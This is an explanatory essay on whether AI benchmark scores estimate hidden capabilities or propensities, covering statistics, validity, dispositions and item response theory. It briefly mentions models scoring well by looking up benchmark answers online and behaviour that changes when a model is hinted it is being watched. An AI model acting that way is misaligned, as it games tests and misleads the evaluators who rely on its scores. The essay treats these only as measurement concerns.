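# Whether evaluation scores estimate hidden properties of AI models

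## What an evaluation score is and what it is taken to show

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks and grade what it produces. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many groups run on many models to compare them. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and customers consult them before choosing one. Regulators have begun to use them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

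People who read evaluation scores rarely care about the particular tasks. They expect a model that solved some mathematics problems to solve others, or they take its score as a sign of something that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning skill or a tendency to deceive. Psychologists and educators have argued for generations about what a test can show about the people who take it, and AI researchers have recently borrowed much of their vocabulary.

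### From an item to a published score

An item is one question or task in a test. GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, consists of multiple-choice items in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts, on which specialists do better than outsiders. It tests capability, meaning what a model can do. An evaluator runs it with a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to give the test to a model. The harness sends the model each question with its answer options, extracts the chosen option from the reply and compares it with the answer key. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The results for all the models form a table with one row per model and one column per item, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix. A model's score, the figure that developers publish, is the average of its row.

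A safety test works the same way, but the grading is harder. Salaudeen and colleagues outline one in which the items are scenarios where a person asks a language model for medical advice and a bad answer could do serious damage. The evaluator publishes the share of replies that are harmful, for instance because they contain misinformation. No answer key settles whether advice is harmful, so each reply has to be judged, often by another language model using a rubric, a written list of criteria for each grade. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking a representative sample of these verdicts against human judgement.

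Evaluators make choices that affect the published score but that readers rarely notice, such as how many attempts the model gets at each item. Suppose a model solves each item on 30% of its attempts, independently from one attempt to the next. With one attempt per item, it will score about 30%. If the evaluator counts an item as passed when any of five attempts succeeds, the same model will score about 83%, because it fails all five only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time. The higher figure may suit a programmer who can run five candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a patient who will read only one reply.

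### Three claims from one result

Take the plainest case: a mathematics test of 100 items, one attempt at each, and a model that passes 60. People draw claims of quite different reach from such a result:

1. The model passed 60 of these 100 items.
2. The model would pass about 60% of similar items.
3. The model has a certain level of mathematical ability.

Each claim goes further than the one above it, and may be false where that one is true.

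The log of the run shows that the model passed 60 of these items. It records the model version, the settings, the replies and how the grader marked them. A bug can make the log wrong, but establishing the score requires no theory of mathematics or of minds. A model can also reach this score partly by cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists searching for benchmark answers online among the ways models score highly without solving the task. A model that found ten of its 60 correct answers this way would still have passed 60 items, but we should not expect it to pass 60% of new items whose answers are not online.

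### From these items to similar items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard statistical treatment of the claim about similar items. This treatment assumes that the test's makers drew the 100 items at random from an infinite, unseen population of such items. The model has a true pass rate over that population, and the observed 60% is an estimate of it. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from roughly 50% to 70%. If one drew many sets of 100 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

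This interval is wide, and it narrows slowly as items are added. Halving it takes four times as many items, and estimating the rate to within one point either way would take about 9,200. The same uncertainty affects rankings. If another model passes 65 of the same 100 items, treating the two scores as independent gives its five-point lead a standard error of 6.8 points. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, because many of the same items are usually hard for both, and that shared part of the error cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead drops to 4.8 points. The 95% interval for the lead still runs from about −4.5 to +14.5 points, so 100 items are not enough to show which model is better.

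The interval is too wide for readers who only want to know how a model does on the fixed set of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions like them. When estimating benchmark accuracy, the only randomness comes from the model's replies, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which items happened to be included in the test. NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

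Repeating each item several times and averaging the results reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the replies. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, even endless repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance. A single run can mislead, because two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, opens with this warning.

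The simple formula holds only if the items are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. In the extreme case, our 100 items form ten groups of ten, and the model passes or fails each group as a whole. The test then contains only ten independent observations, so the standard error is about 15 points and the interval runs from 30% to 90%. The effect is smaller in real benchmarks but not negligible. Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was 1.34 points, while the simple formula gave 0.44.

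Safety tests have a different problem, because the rates they measure are often near zero. If a model gives no harmful replies in 100 independent medical scenarios, the formula gives a standard error of zero. That is wrong, because a model that gives harmful advice 3% of the time would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The formula relies on an approximation that needs many harmful and many harmless replies, so an evaluator who sees only one kind has to use another method.

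Even a correctly computed interval accounts only for chance in which items were drawn. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists three conditions that together are enough to carry a score over to similar items: the test data are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), they are a random sample from a single population, and there are enough of them. The 4.9 points reflect the number of items and are calculated on the assumption that the other two conditions hold. In practice, people write test items or collect them from wherever they can, rather than drawing them at random from an endless population. NIST's analysis of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a version of GPQA, found that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a version with more chemistry would presumably have given lower scores without any change in the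 models. Wrong answer keys or a different harness can also shift a score, and the interval doesn't account for either. These errors don't shrink as the test grows, so a hundred thousand items with the same slant would give a very narrow interval around the wrong score.

ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, is large enough for sampling error to be small. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when other researchers rebuilt its test set, following the original collection method as closely as they could, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. Those who rebuilt it attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were collected. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so a claim that one model is better than another can hold on new items even when the models' scores change.

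### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score would repeat if one tested the same model again in the same way. *Reliability*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Testing a model the same way twice is difficult. The chapter attributes most of the variation between evaluation runs to changes in prompt format, randomness in the replies, disagreement among judges and the selection of test items. These sources of variation need different remedies. Adding items, for example, does not reduce disagreement among judges.

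Statisticians often express reliability as the proportion of the variation in scores across models that reflects real differences between the models. It therefore depends on which models are compared. Suppose a single model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models whose true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. Among closely matched models whose true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability on the same test is 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. A benchmark that is very good at separating weak models from strong ones may be close to useless for ranking the strongest.

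Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The psychometrician Denny Borsboom defines validity more strictly, requiring that the property being measured exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, uses the causal definition to say what validity is and treats gathering evidence as the way to find out whether a test has it.

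A score can be reliable without being valid. The same chapter describes an imaginary coding benchmark that gives nearly the same ranking on every run and passes every internal check. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the highest-scoring models are the ones whose training data included that site. The scores therefore reflect memory of particular solutions, and adding more runs or more items from the site would only measure that memory more precisely. Validity does require reliability, however, because a score that came out differently every time could not be evidence of anything about the model.

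### Criterion and construct

The evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim is about. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, an abstract concept that cannot. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A test's construct is the concept its makers want it to measure. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that it can also answer the textbook questions is a modest step, and one can check it by giving the system those questions. No single further test would settle the much larger inference that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

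Two of the three claims about the mathematics test concern a criterion, passing items, and the third concerns a construct, ability. The same distinction applies to the medical safety test, where the rate of harmful replies in a stated kind of scenario is a criterion and the model's trustworthiness is a construct. A single press release may include both kinds of claim.

A claim about a criterion can concern something very different from the test itself. For example, one can check whether models with higher GPQA scores do better in a doctoral qualifying examination by giving them the examination and comparing the results. If the scores predict the results, they are good for that use even if people disagree about what GPQA measures. Claims about constructs can't be checked this directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for evidence that performance carries over to other tests of the same construct,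 and for an argument that the items represent the construct and that the grading reflects success at it. For hidden capabilities of language models, they also ask for a theory of what the construct is and how it relates to others. For the mathematics test, this would mean showing, among other things, that the model does comparably well when it has to write out a proof, and that mathematical ability is different from a good memory for published problems. A claim about the model's level of ability must also account for the difficulty of the items, because a model that scores 60% on this test might score 90% on an easier set of items and 20% on a harder one.

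A construct is a concept, and a concept may correspond to nothing in the world. A latent property is a property of the model that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from the model's behaviour. People disagree about whether models have latent properties that match constructs such as reasoning or honesty, and about whether it matters. Realists hold that scores, properly handled, estimate real properties of models. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), the Stanford textbook, builds on a similar premise. Instrumentalists hold that scores contribute to useful summaries, and they judge a summary by what it helps people predict and decide. Sceptics hold that scores show only performance on the test.

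## What kind of property a capability or a propensity would be

Psychologists were debating what kind of properties intelligence and personality are long before anyone tested a language model. People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and a statistician can fit a statistical model that explains this pattern with a single unobserved quantity, called a latent variable. Fitting the model doesn't settle whether the quantity exists outside the mathematics. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) examines the possible answers for psychology, and much of its reasoning also applies to AI.

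### A cause behind the answers

A realist about mathematical ability holds that a model has a certain amount of it whether or not anyone tests the model, and that this ability is why it passes some items and fails others. Suppose half the models in a group are strong at algebra and pass any algebra item 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass 20% of the time. The pass rate for the whole group is 55%, but a model that has passed one item will pass a second about 77% of the time, because it is probably one of the strong ones. Once we know that a model is strong, knowing its result on the first item doesn't help us predict its result on the second. Psychometricians call this local independence. Among test takers with the same value of the latent variable, results on different items are statistically independent, so the variable accounts for all of the association between them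 in the whole group.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that people who use such statistical models to estimate ability have already accepted realism about it, even if they say otherwise. An evaluator who ranks one AI model above another allows that the ranking may be wrong, and the statistical theory gives the probability of such a mistake. But the ranking can be wrong only if there is a true order. Bayesian statistics also assumes that the ability has a true value, because it starts by spreading a total probability of one over the values the ability might have.

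They concede that this makes realism the natural reading of the practice, but not the only possible one. A critic could say that a model's "true" ability is shorthand for its pass rate on an endless supply of similar items. That rate involves no hidden cause, yet an evaluator who has seen only 100 items can still be wrong about it.

A good fit also doesn't show that the cause exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the outcomes were treated as answers to test items. The results fit a standard statistical model of ability perfectly, though nobody has an ability to toss heads. A good fit also doesn't show what form the latent variable takes. The algebra example assumed two kinds of model, strong and weak, but a single ability that varies by degree could produce the same averages and correlations. For the same reason, it's impossible to tell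 from correlations alone whether people vary along the five personality traits that psychologists usually measure or fall into six types.

### Ability as whatever the test measures

The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept means only the set of operations used to measure it. Operationalists, who take this view, don't look for anything behind the scores. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already said something similar in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered this as a starting definition, which later observation might extend. He was responding to public alarm over a report by Army psychologists that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that the figure described only what the tests tested. He noted that skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life, and that some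 competent army surgeons had done badly on the tests. The same caution can be applied to AI benchmarks. If "mathematical ability" means only what a certain benchmark measures, a high score implies nothing about research mathematics.

A problem with strict operationalism is that it gives every test its own ability. Borsboom and colleagues use the example of a test with three items, a, b and c. For a strict operationalist, a and b together measure one thing and b and c another, so the full test cannot measure a single ability. Adaptive testing, which gives people different items but places everyone on one scale, makes no sense on this view, and neither does correcting a benchmark. If an evaluator fixes a wrong answer in the key, the operationalist has to say that the test now measures a new ability, whereas we would like to say that it measures the same ability more accurately.

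Boring didn't hold to the strict view himself. Later in the same article, he uses correlations between tests to argue that many abilities share a common factor, which he compares to the power that drives different machines. This view is close to realism, because it treats intelligence as something that many tests detect imperfectly.

Instrumentalists value a latent variable for the summaries and predictions it provides, so they can call two versions of a benchmark tests of the same ability whenever doing so is useful. Borsboom and colleagues object that this view doesn't explain why the predictions succeed, and that instrumentalists have no principled reason to weight the items as the latent variable model prescribes. Instrumentalists can answer the second objection by choosing whichever weights predict best. The first is harder to answer, but it matters only to people who want more from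 a score than prediction.

### Common causes and indexes

A measure is reflective if the property causes the scores, and formative if people build the index from the scores. Borsboom and colleagues' reflective example is a dominance questionnaire, where being dominant makes people agree more readily with "I would make a good military leader". Their formative example is socioeconomic status, which researchers put together from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves a person's status, but the improved status doesn't cause the pay rise.

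The Apgar score, which hospital staff give to newborn babies, is formative too. Staff rate heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and add up the ratings for a total out of 10. The total summarises the five ratings and isn't taken to measure a hidden quantity that causes them. Two babies may both score 7 for different reasons, but the score is still useful because staff can quickly see from a low total that a baby may need help. Dropping skin colour would produce a different index, whereas dropping one item from a long reflective questionnaire would only make it a slightly less precise measure of the same trait.

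Many AI benchmarks look more like the Apgar score than like the dominance questionnaire. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) report that MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, has 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law. Law therefore counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average. If the average is an index, these weights are a choice, and a user who cares about chemistry can choose others. If it is supposed to reflect general intelligence, giving law more weight requires evidence that legal questions are a better sign of it. Sühr and colleagues note that it would be absurd to claim that extra training on legal questions makes a model more intelligent in general, yet such training could raise its average.

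Even human intelligence, the usual example of a reflective measure, may be formative. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, in *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), defend Boring's slogan with the mutualism model, in which different mental abilities strengthen one another as they develop. Under this model, test scores correlate without a common cause, and general intelligence is an index with no causal role. They conclude that looking for it in the genes or the brain would be useless if the model is right, and that the choice between indices rests mainly on how well each predicts. *Life Beyond “General Intelligence”* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*) reaches a similar view of IQ from process-overlap theory, which explains the correlations by mental processes that different tests share.

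Borsboom co-wrote both the 2003 realist argument and this defence of Boring, and the two are compatible. People who fit a reflective model assume a real cause, but that is no reason to think such a model is right for every test.

### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are stable features of a system that we describe by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Similarly, a model has a mathematical capability even when nobody is giving it mathematics problems.

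A disposition can be written as a function, p(v | π, θ), which gives the probability of a behaviour in a given situation for a given system. The behaviour, v, might be giving the correct answer. π stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, such as the number of steps in a problem, and θ stands for the hidden properties of the particular system. The vertical bar means "given". An evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs, and the resulting curve is the measurement.

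A curve of success rate against the number of steps in a problem can distinguish models with the same overall score. For example, on an arithmetic test with 50 two-step and 50 eight-step problems, one model might pass 48 of the short problems and 12 of the long ones, while another passes 30 of each. Both score 60%. On a new test of only eight-step problems, we would expect the first model to score about 24% and the second about 60%.

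Voudouris and colleagues take three requirements for dispositions from the philosophical literature. First, a disposition must have a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and the situation together cause the behaviour. A glass, for example, breaks because of its material and the force of the blow. Second, dispositions must come in degrees, so that one glass can be more fragile than another. Third, it must be possible to compare two systems even if nobody has tested them under identical conditions.

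Comparability is a demanding requirement. In the arithmetic example, one model is better at short problems and the other at long ones, so neither has more arithmetical capability overall. An evaluator can still compare the two whole curves, or ask how many steps each model can handle before its success rate drops below some threshold. But the evaluator chooses the threshold, and when the curves cross, a different choice can reverse the ranking.

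On this account, capabilities and propensities differ in which part of π matters. A capability shows in how behaviour changes with the demands of a task, and a propensity in how it changes with incentives, such as a sympathetic reason for a harmful request or a hint that someone is watching. The formula is the same for both, but the curves may have different shapes, because success normally falls as tasks get harder, whereas an incentive can push behaviour either way. Voudouris and colleagues treat demands and incentives as conceptually independent, though in practice one edit to a prompt can change both. For example, a long plea from a desperate user adds an incentive and also gives the model more text to process.

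To show what a benchmark average leaves out, Voudouris and colleagues imagine people with no theory of heat trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. These people dip in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, along with a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They count how many of the liquids passed the mark, whether the chocolate melted and who flinched. Five of the eight indicators respond, so they declare that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The figure tends to rise with the real temperature, but it would differ with another set of indicators, and it gives no basis for predicting anything outside the range they tried. Voudouris and colleagues think a benchmark score of 62.5% has the same faults. A defender of benchmarks might reply that the same eight indicators would usually identify the hotter of two cups, and that a leaderboard is only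 meant to rank models.

They propose four steps for measuring a disposition properly. For arithmetic, the evaluator would first state exactly which system is under test. Next, the evaluator would hypothesize what makes arithmetic hard for that system, perhaps the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The evaluator would then assign values to these features before testing, without looking at which problems models fail. Finally, the evaluator would vary the features systematically, repeat each measurement and map how the success rate changes.

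The third of these steps matters most to them because it prevents circular reasoning. If a hard problem is defined as one that models tend to fail, its difficulty can't explain why they fail it, and ability estimates based on that difficulty depend on the choice of models tested.

Their example of a propensity is less convincing. They call it honesty under pressure, but they would record whether the system gives procedural advice that its rules forbid. A model could refuse every such request and still lie about other things, or it could give the forbidden advice truthfully. Measuring the curve carefully would not fix this mismatch between the name and the behaviour.

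The account is modestly realist. Voudouris and colleagues hold that something in the system helps to cause the behaviour, but they don't require anyone to identify it, just as people knew that glass was fragile before they understood its structure. An instrumentalist could therefore accept all of their curves as better tools for prediction. A smooth curve also doesn't show that θ is a single property. Success on eight-step problems might depend on several unrelated things that all get worse as problems get longer.

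### Which system a score describes

A disposition has to belong to something, and "the model" is ambiguous. It may mean the weights, the numbers a language model learns in training that determine how it responds. It may mean the weights together with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation) and settings that control how random the replies are. Or it may mean the whole product, including its search tools and the filters that block dangerous replies.

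Voudouris and colleagues compare the last case to a wine glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the box and the glass together are harder to break. Similarly, a model's weights may be able to produce dangerous instructions that a filter keeps the product from showing to users. Both the weights' ability and the product's behavior matter to a safety evaluator, because the filter can fail and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without it. If a developer improves the filter, the product becomes safer but the weights stay the same, so an evaluator can't tell whether an earlier score is out of date without specifying whether it describes the product or the weights.

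Some tests also include people in the system. In an uplift study, researchers give volunteers access to a model and see whether it helps them do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result may depend more on the volunteers' skills, motivation and teamwork than on the model. The result describes those volunteers using the model, and other people might do better or worse with it.

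The choice of system also decides what counts as measurement error. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose this equation for a model's result on one item:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on item i, and θᵢ is now the true score on that item alone. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the question's wording, r(h) the shift due to settings such as randomness, and g(c) the shift due to context such as the system prompt. The dots stand for other such influences, and εᵢ is random noise. Averaging over many runs removes the noise but not the shifts. The effect of one developer's system prompt is a distortion if the evaluator wants to describe the weights, but it is part of the result if the evaluator wants to describe the product, since every user gets that prompt.

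A prompt can also give a model a persona, and some researchers put a personality questionnaire to many personas of one model. Sühr and colleagues note that the field has not agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. The choice affects the statistics because it determines whether a hundred personas of one model count as one test taker in a hundred situations or as a hundred test takers.

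### Whether human trait concepts apply to AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that treating a model's results on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is there. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists designed the tests for people and checked them on human samples. Human personality, for example, is defined through differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it isn't clear that a language model has anything that corresponds to feeling.

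Personality questionnaires show how easily the error arises. Sühr and colleagues discuss one that scores five traits from 1 to 5, with human averages ranging from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness. A model that always chose the neutral option would score 3 on every trait. So would one that strongly agreed with everything, because the questionnaire balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", which it scores in reverse. A model can therefore score close to the human average without having anything like a personality. Some larger models do seem to repeat one answer in this way.

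Sühr and colleagues ask for evidence of measurement invariance, without claiming to prove that models lack personality. Measurement invariance means that a test works the same way for different groups. Formally, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of answers X, ξ (xi) is the trait, y is a particular level of it and g is a group. Among test takers with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers doesn't depend on their group. Researchers can't observe ξ, so they fit a statistical model to each group and check whether the items relate to the trait in the same way. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, language models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't vary together the way human answers do. Either the questionnaire doesn't work for language models, or personality in them is something different, if they have it at all.

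This objection is to borrowing human traits, so models may still have measurable traits of their own. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to look for such traits, some of which may have no human counterpart. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers shouldn't simply give human tests to language models, but they defend using psychology's methods for checking whether a test supports a claim.

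A theory of capability for AI would have to explain how an ability produces answers, in enough detail that evidence could refute it. Jo and Wilson collect five candidates from human testing. The simplest, classical test theory, treats each result as a true score plus random error. Evaluators who report a plain average rely on this theory, usually without saying so. Item response theory explains each result by the test taker's ability and the characteristics of the item. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a test taker either has or lacks. Bayesian network models also include dependencies between skills, and response time models also use how long each answer takes.

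These theories can predict different results for the same problem. For example, an AI model that can add but not subtract might be given 3 + 4 − 1. In one version of the cognitive diagnostic model, a test taker needs every relevant skill, while in another, any one of them is enough. If test takers who meet the condition slip up 5% of the time, and those who don't meet it guess correctly 20% of the time, the first version predicts a 20% success rate and the second predicts 95%. An evaluator who has tested the two skills separately can check which prediction is right.

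Jo and Wilson accept that theories made for people need changes before they fit AI. A slow answer may be a sign of careful thought in a person, but in a language model it may only mean that the servers were busy, so they suggest using the amount of computation the model spent on the answer instead. They also say that these theories share the assumption that errors are random, which current AI systems violate because changes in wording and context shift results systematically. They deal with this by assuming that the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways of asking a question. A benchmark with only one wording of each question can't test that assumption.

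So it is possible to state a theory of AI capability and derive predictions from it, which answers the charge that capability in AI is too vague to test. Jo and Wilson apply several of the five theories to the same benchmark results and find that the reported performance can depend strongly on which theory the evaluator assumes. They don't claim that any of the five is correct, and no theory of AI capability has yet survived serious testing.

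### Evidence that could separate the positions

Much of the evidence evaluators collect can't distinguish realism from its rivals. A realist and an instrumentalist who fit the same equation to the same results will get the same numbers and make the same forecast for the next 100 items. Borsboom and colleagues describe two statistical models, one with a single latent variable and the other with two, that predict exactly the same pattern of variation in the scores. If one fits, so does the other, however much data of that kind anyone gathers.

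If a property causes a test taker's answers, changing the property should change the answers. Comparisons between test takers don't show this by themselves, so interventions are more informative. Borsboom and colleagues use Einstein as an example. Differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their scores, but it doesn't follow that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. The usual statistical model treats his intelligence as a constant, so his answers can't vary with it. In that model, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" is a comparison between Einstein and someone else. Height is different, because we can put Einstein in platform shoes and see whether he reaches a higher shelf.

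Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual, not only between people. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

Psychologists can't easily test those assumptions. To find out whether a statistical model holds for one person, they would have to give that person the same item repeatedly and erase the memory of it each time, a thought experiment the literature calls brainwashing. Evaluators can routinely do this with a language model by starting a new conversation, which retains nothing from the last one. Researchers can also alter the language model itself, which Sühr and colleagues count as an advantage of machine learning over psychology. They mention reordering the answer options and giving models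 additional training on the task before comparing them.

Additional training could help distinguish a common cause from an index. Suppose researchers train a model further on eight-step addition and then test it on multiplication, fractions and word problems. If a single arithmetical ability underlies all of these, the model should improve on all of them. If "arithmetic" is an index, the model may improve only at addition, and its average will rise only because its addition score did. Similarly, if honesty is a single propensity, training a model not to lie about its sources should also reduce its lies about its own mistakes. A broad improvement would not be conclusive, because the training might have changed several properties at once, such as how carefully the model checks its work and how well it follows instructions. Researchers would need further interventions that changed one of these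 properties without changing the others.

Even after a clear result, an instrumentalist could adopt the model with a common cause because it predicts the effects of training better, without agreeing with the realist that the cause is real. The two sides would then expect the same observations but disagree about whether successful prediction needs an explanation.

The choice between a common cause and an index matters most where direct testing is impossible. No evaluator can ask a model to design a working virus to see whether it would succeed. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it breaks. Engineers can do this because they have good reason to think the same properties govern the material under light and heavy loads. Before extrapolating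 from harmless to dangerous biology, evaluators would have to show that success in both depends on the same features of the task and the same properties of the model.

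## How right and wrong answers become an estimate of ability

Unlike a plain score, item response theory (IRT) accounts for how hard the test items were. It places the test taker's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. Psychometricians developed it for exams in which people may answer different questions, and AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to scores from many benchmarks.

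### From five answers to an estimate

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model:

p = σ(θ − b)

Here p is the probability that an AI model passes the item, θ (theta) is now a single number for the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. One unit of extra ability raises this to 73%, and two units to 88%.

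Suppose a test has five items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model passes three. We estimate the model's ability, θ, as the value that makes this result most probable. In the Rasch model, that is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. A model with ability 0 would pass 2.5 of these items on average, which is too few. At 0.59, the chances of passing the five items are 0.93, 0.83, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20, which add up to 3, so the estimate is 0.59.

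Five answers give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. Each item contributes Fisher information equal to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing it, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that an item is most informative when the chance of passing is 50% and nearly useless when the outcome is almost certain. In our example, the easiest item contributes only 0.06, while the item with difficulty 1 contributes 0.24. The total is 0.83, which gives a standard error of about 1.10 and a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 2.7.

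If every item had been one unit harder, three passes would still have given a score of 60% and a standard error of 1.10, but the ability estimate would have been one unit higher, at 1.59.

The Rasch estimate depends only on how many items the model passed, so a model that failed the two easiest items and passed the three hardest would also get 0.59. That pattern should worry an evaluator because, at this ability, it is about 400 times less likely than passing the three easiest and failing the other two. The answer key may be wrong for the easy items, or the model may have seen answers to the hard ones.

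### Items that discriminate more or less sharply

The two-parameter model allows some items to separate strong models from weak ones better than others:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

The new number, a, is the item's discrimination. If an item has difficulty 0 and a is 2, a model with ability −1 passes 12% of the time and a model with ability 1 passes 88% of the time. If a is 0.5 instead, the same models pass 38% and 62% of the time, so a pass is much weaker evidence of which model we have. The information in an item is now a²p(1 − p). For a model with ability 0, the item with a = 2 therefore gives sixteen times as much information as the item with a = 0.5. Low discrimination can also be a sign of a faulty item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination items had the wrong answer in the answer key.

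Unlike a plain average, the two-parameter model gives more weight to questions with higher discrimination, so a language model's ability estimate depends on which questions it answers correctly. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show the effect on MMLU's questions about high-school government and politics. Models that gave the correct options the same average probability could have clearly different ability estimates, and models derived from Mistral, a family of openly available language models, mostly formed a separate band. When Takayama and Shimizu weighted each question by its discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They caution that this follows from the way the formula computes ability, so it isn't evidence that the families are alike.

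On a multiple-choice test, a model with no relevant ability can still guess correctly. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) accounts for this with a three-parameter statistical model, which adds a minimum chance of a correct answer for each question. For a question with four options, this would be around 25%.

### What a prior adds

Evaluators usually know something about a model before they test it, if only how similar models have done. Bayesian statistics expresses such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the values that ability might have. Suppose the prior for our model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Bayesian estimate is then approximately an average of the prior mean and the estimate from the test, each weighted by its information. The prior carries 1 unit of information and the five answers carry 0.83:

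(1 × 0 + 0.83 × 0.59) / 1.83 ≈ 0.27

The standard deviation of this estimate is 1/√1.83, or about 0.74.

Now suppose the evaluator extends the test to 100 items, twenty at each of the five difficulties, and the same model passes 60. Its pass rate is unchanged, but the answers carry twenty times as much information, so the estimate rises from 0.27 to about 0.56 and its standard deviation falls to about 0.24. The estimate roughly doubles because the prior's share of the information falls from 55% to about 6%. The first estimate was sound given five answers and that prior, and the new one lies well within the uncertainty stated at the time. Someone who saw only the two published figures might wrongly conclude that the evaluator had corrected a mistake.

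A prior can be necessary when a model gets a perfect score. A model with ability 3 would pass all five items 60% of the time, compared with 93% for a model with ability 5 and 99% for a model with ability 7. Raising θ always makes a perfect score more probable, so without a prior, the best estimate is infinite. With the prior above, the best estimate is about 1.38, because the prior makes very high abilities unlikely. If we give the prior a standard deviation of 2, the estimate rises to about 2.57. We can conclude from the score only that the model is probably too strong for the test, and the exact estimate comes largely from the prior. A score of zero causes the same problem in the other direction.

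### Where the difficulties come from

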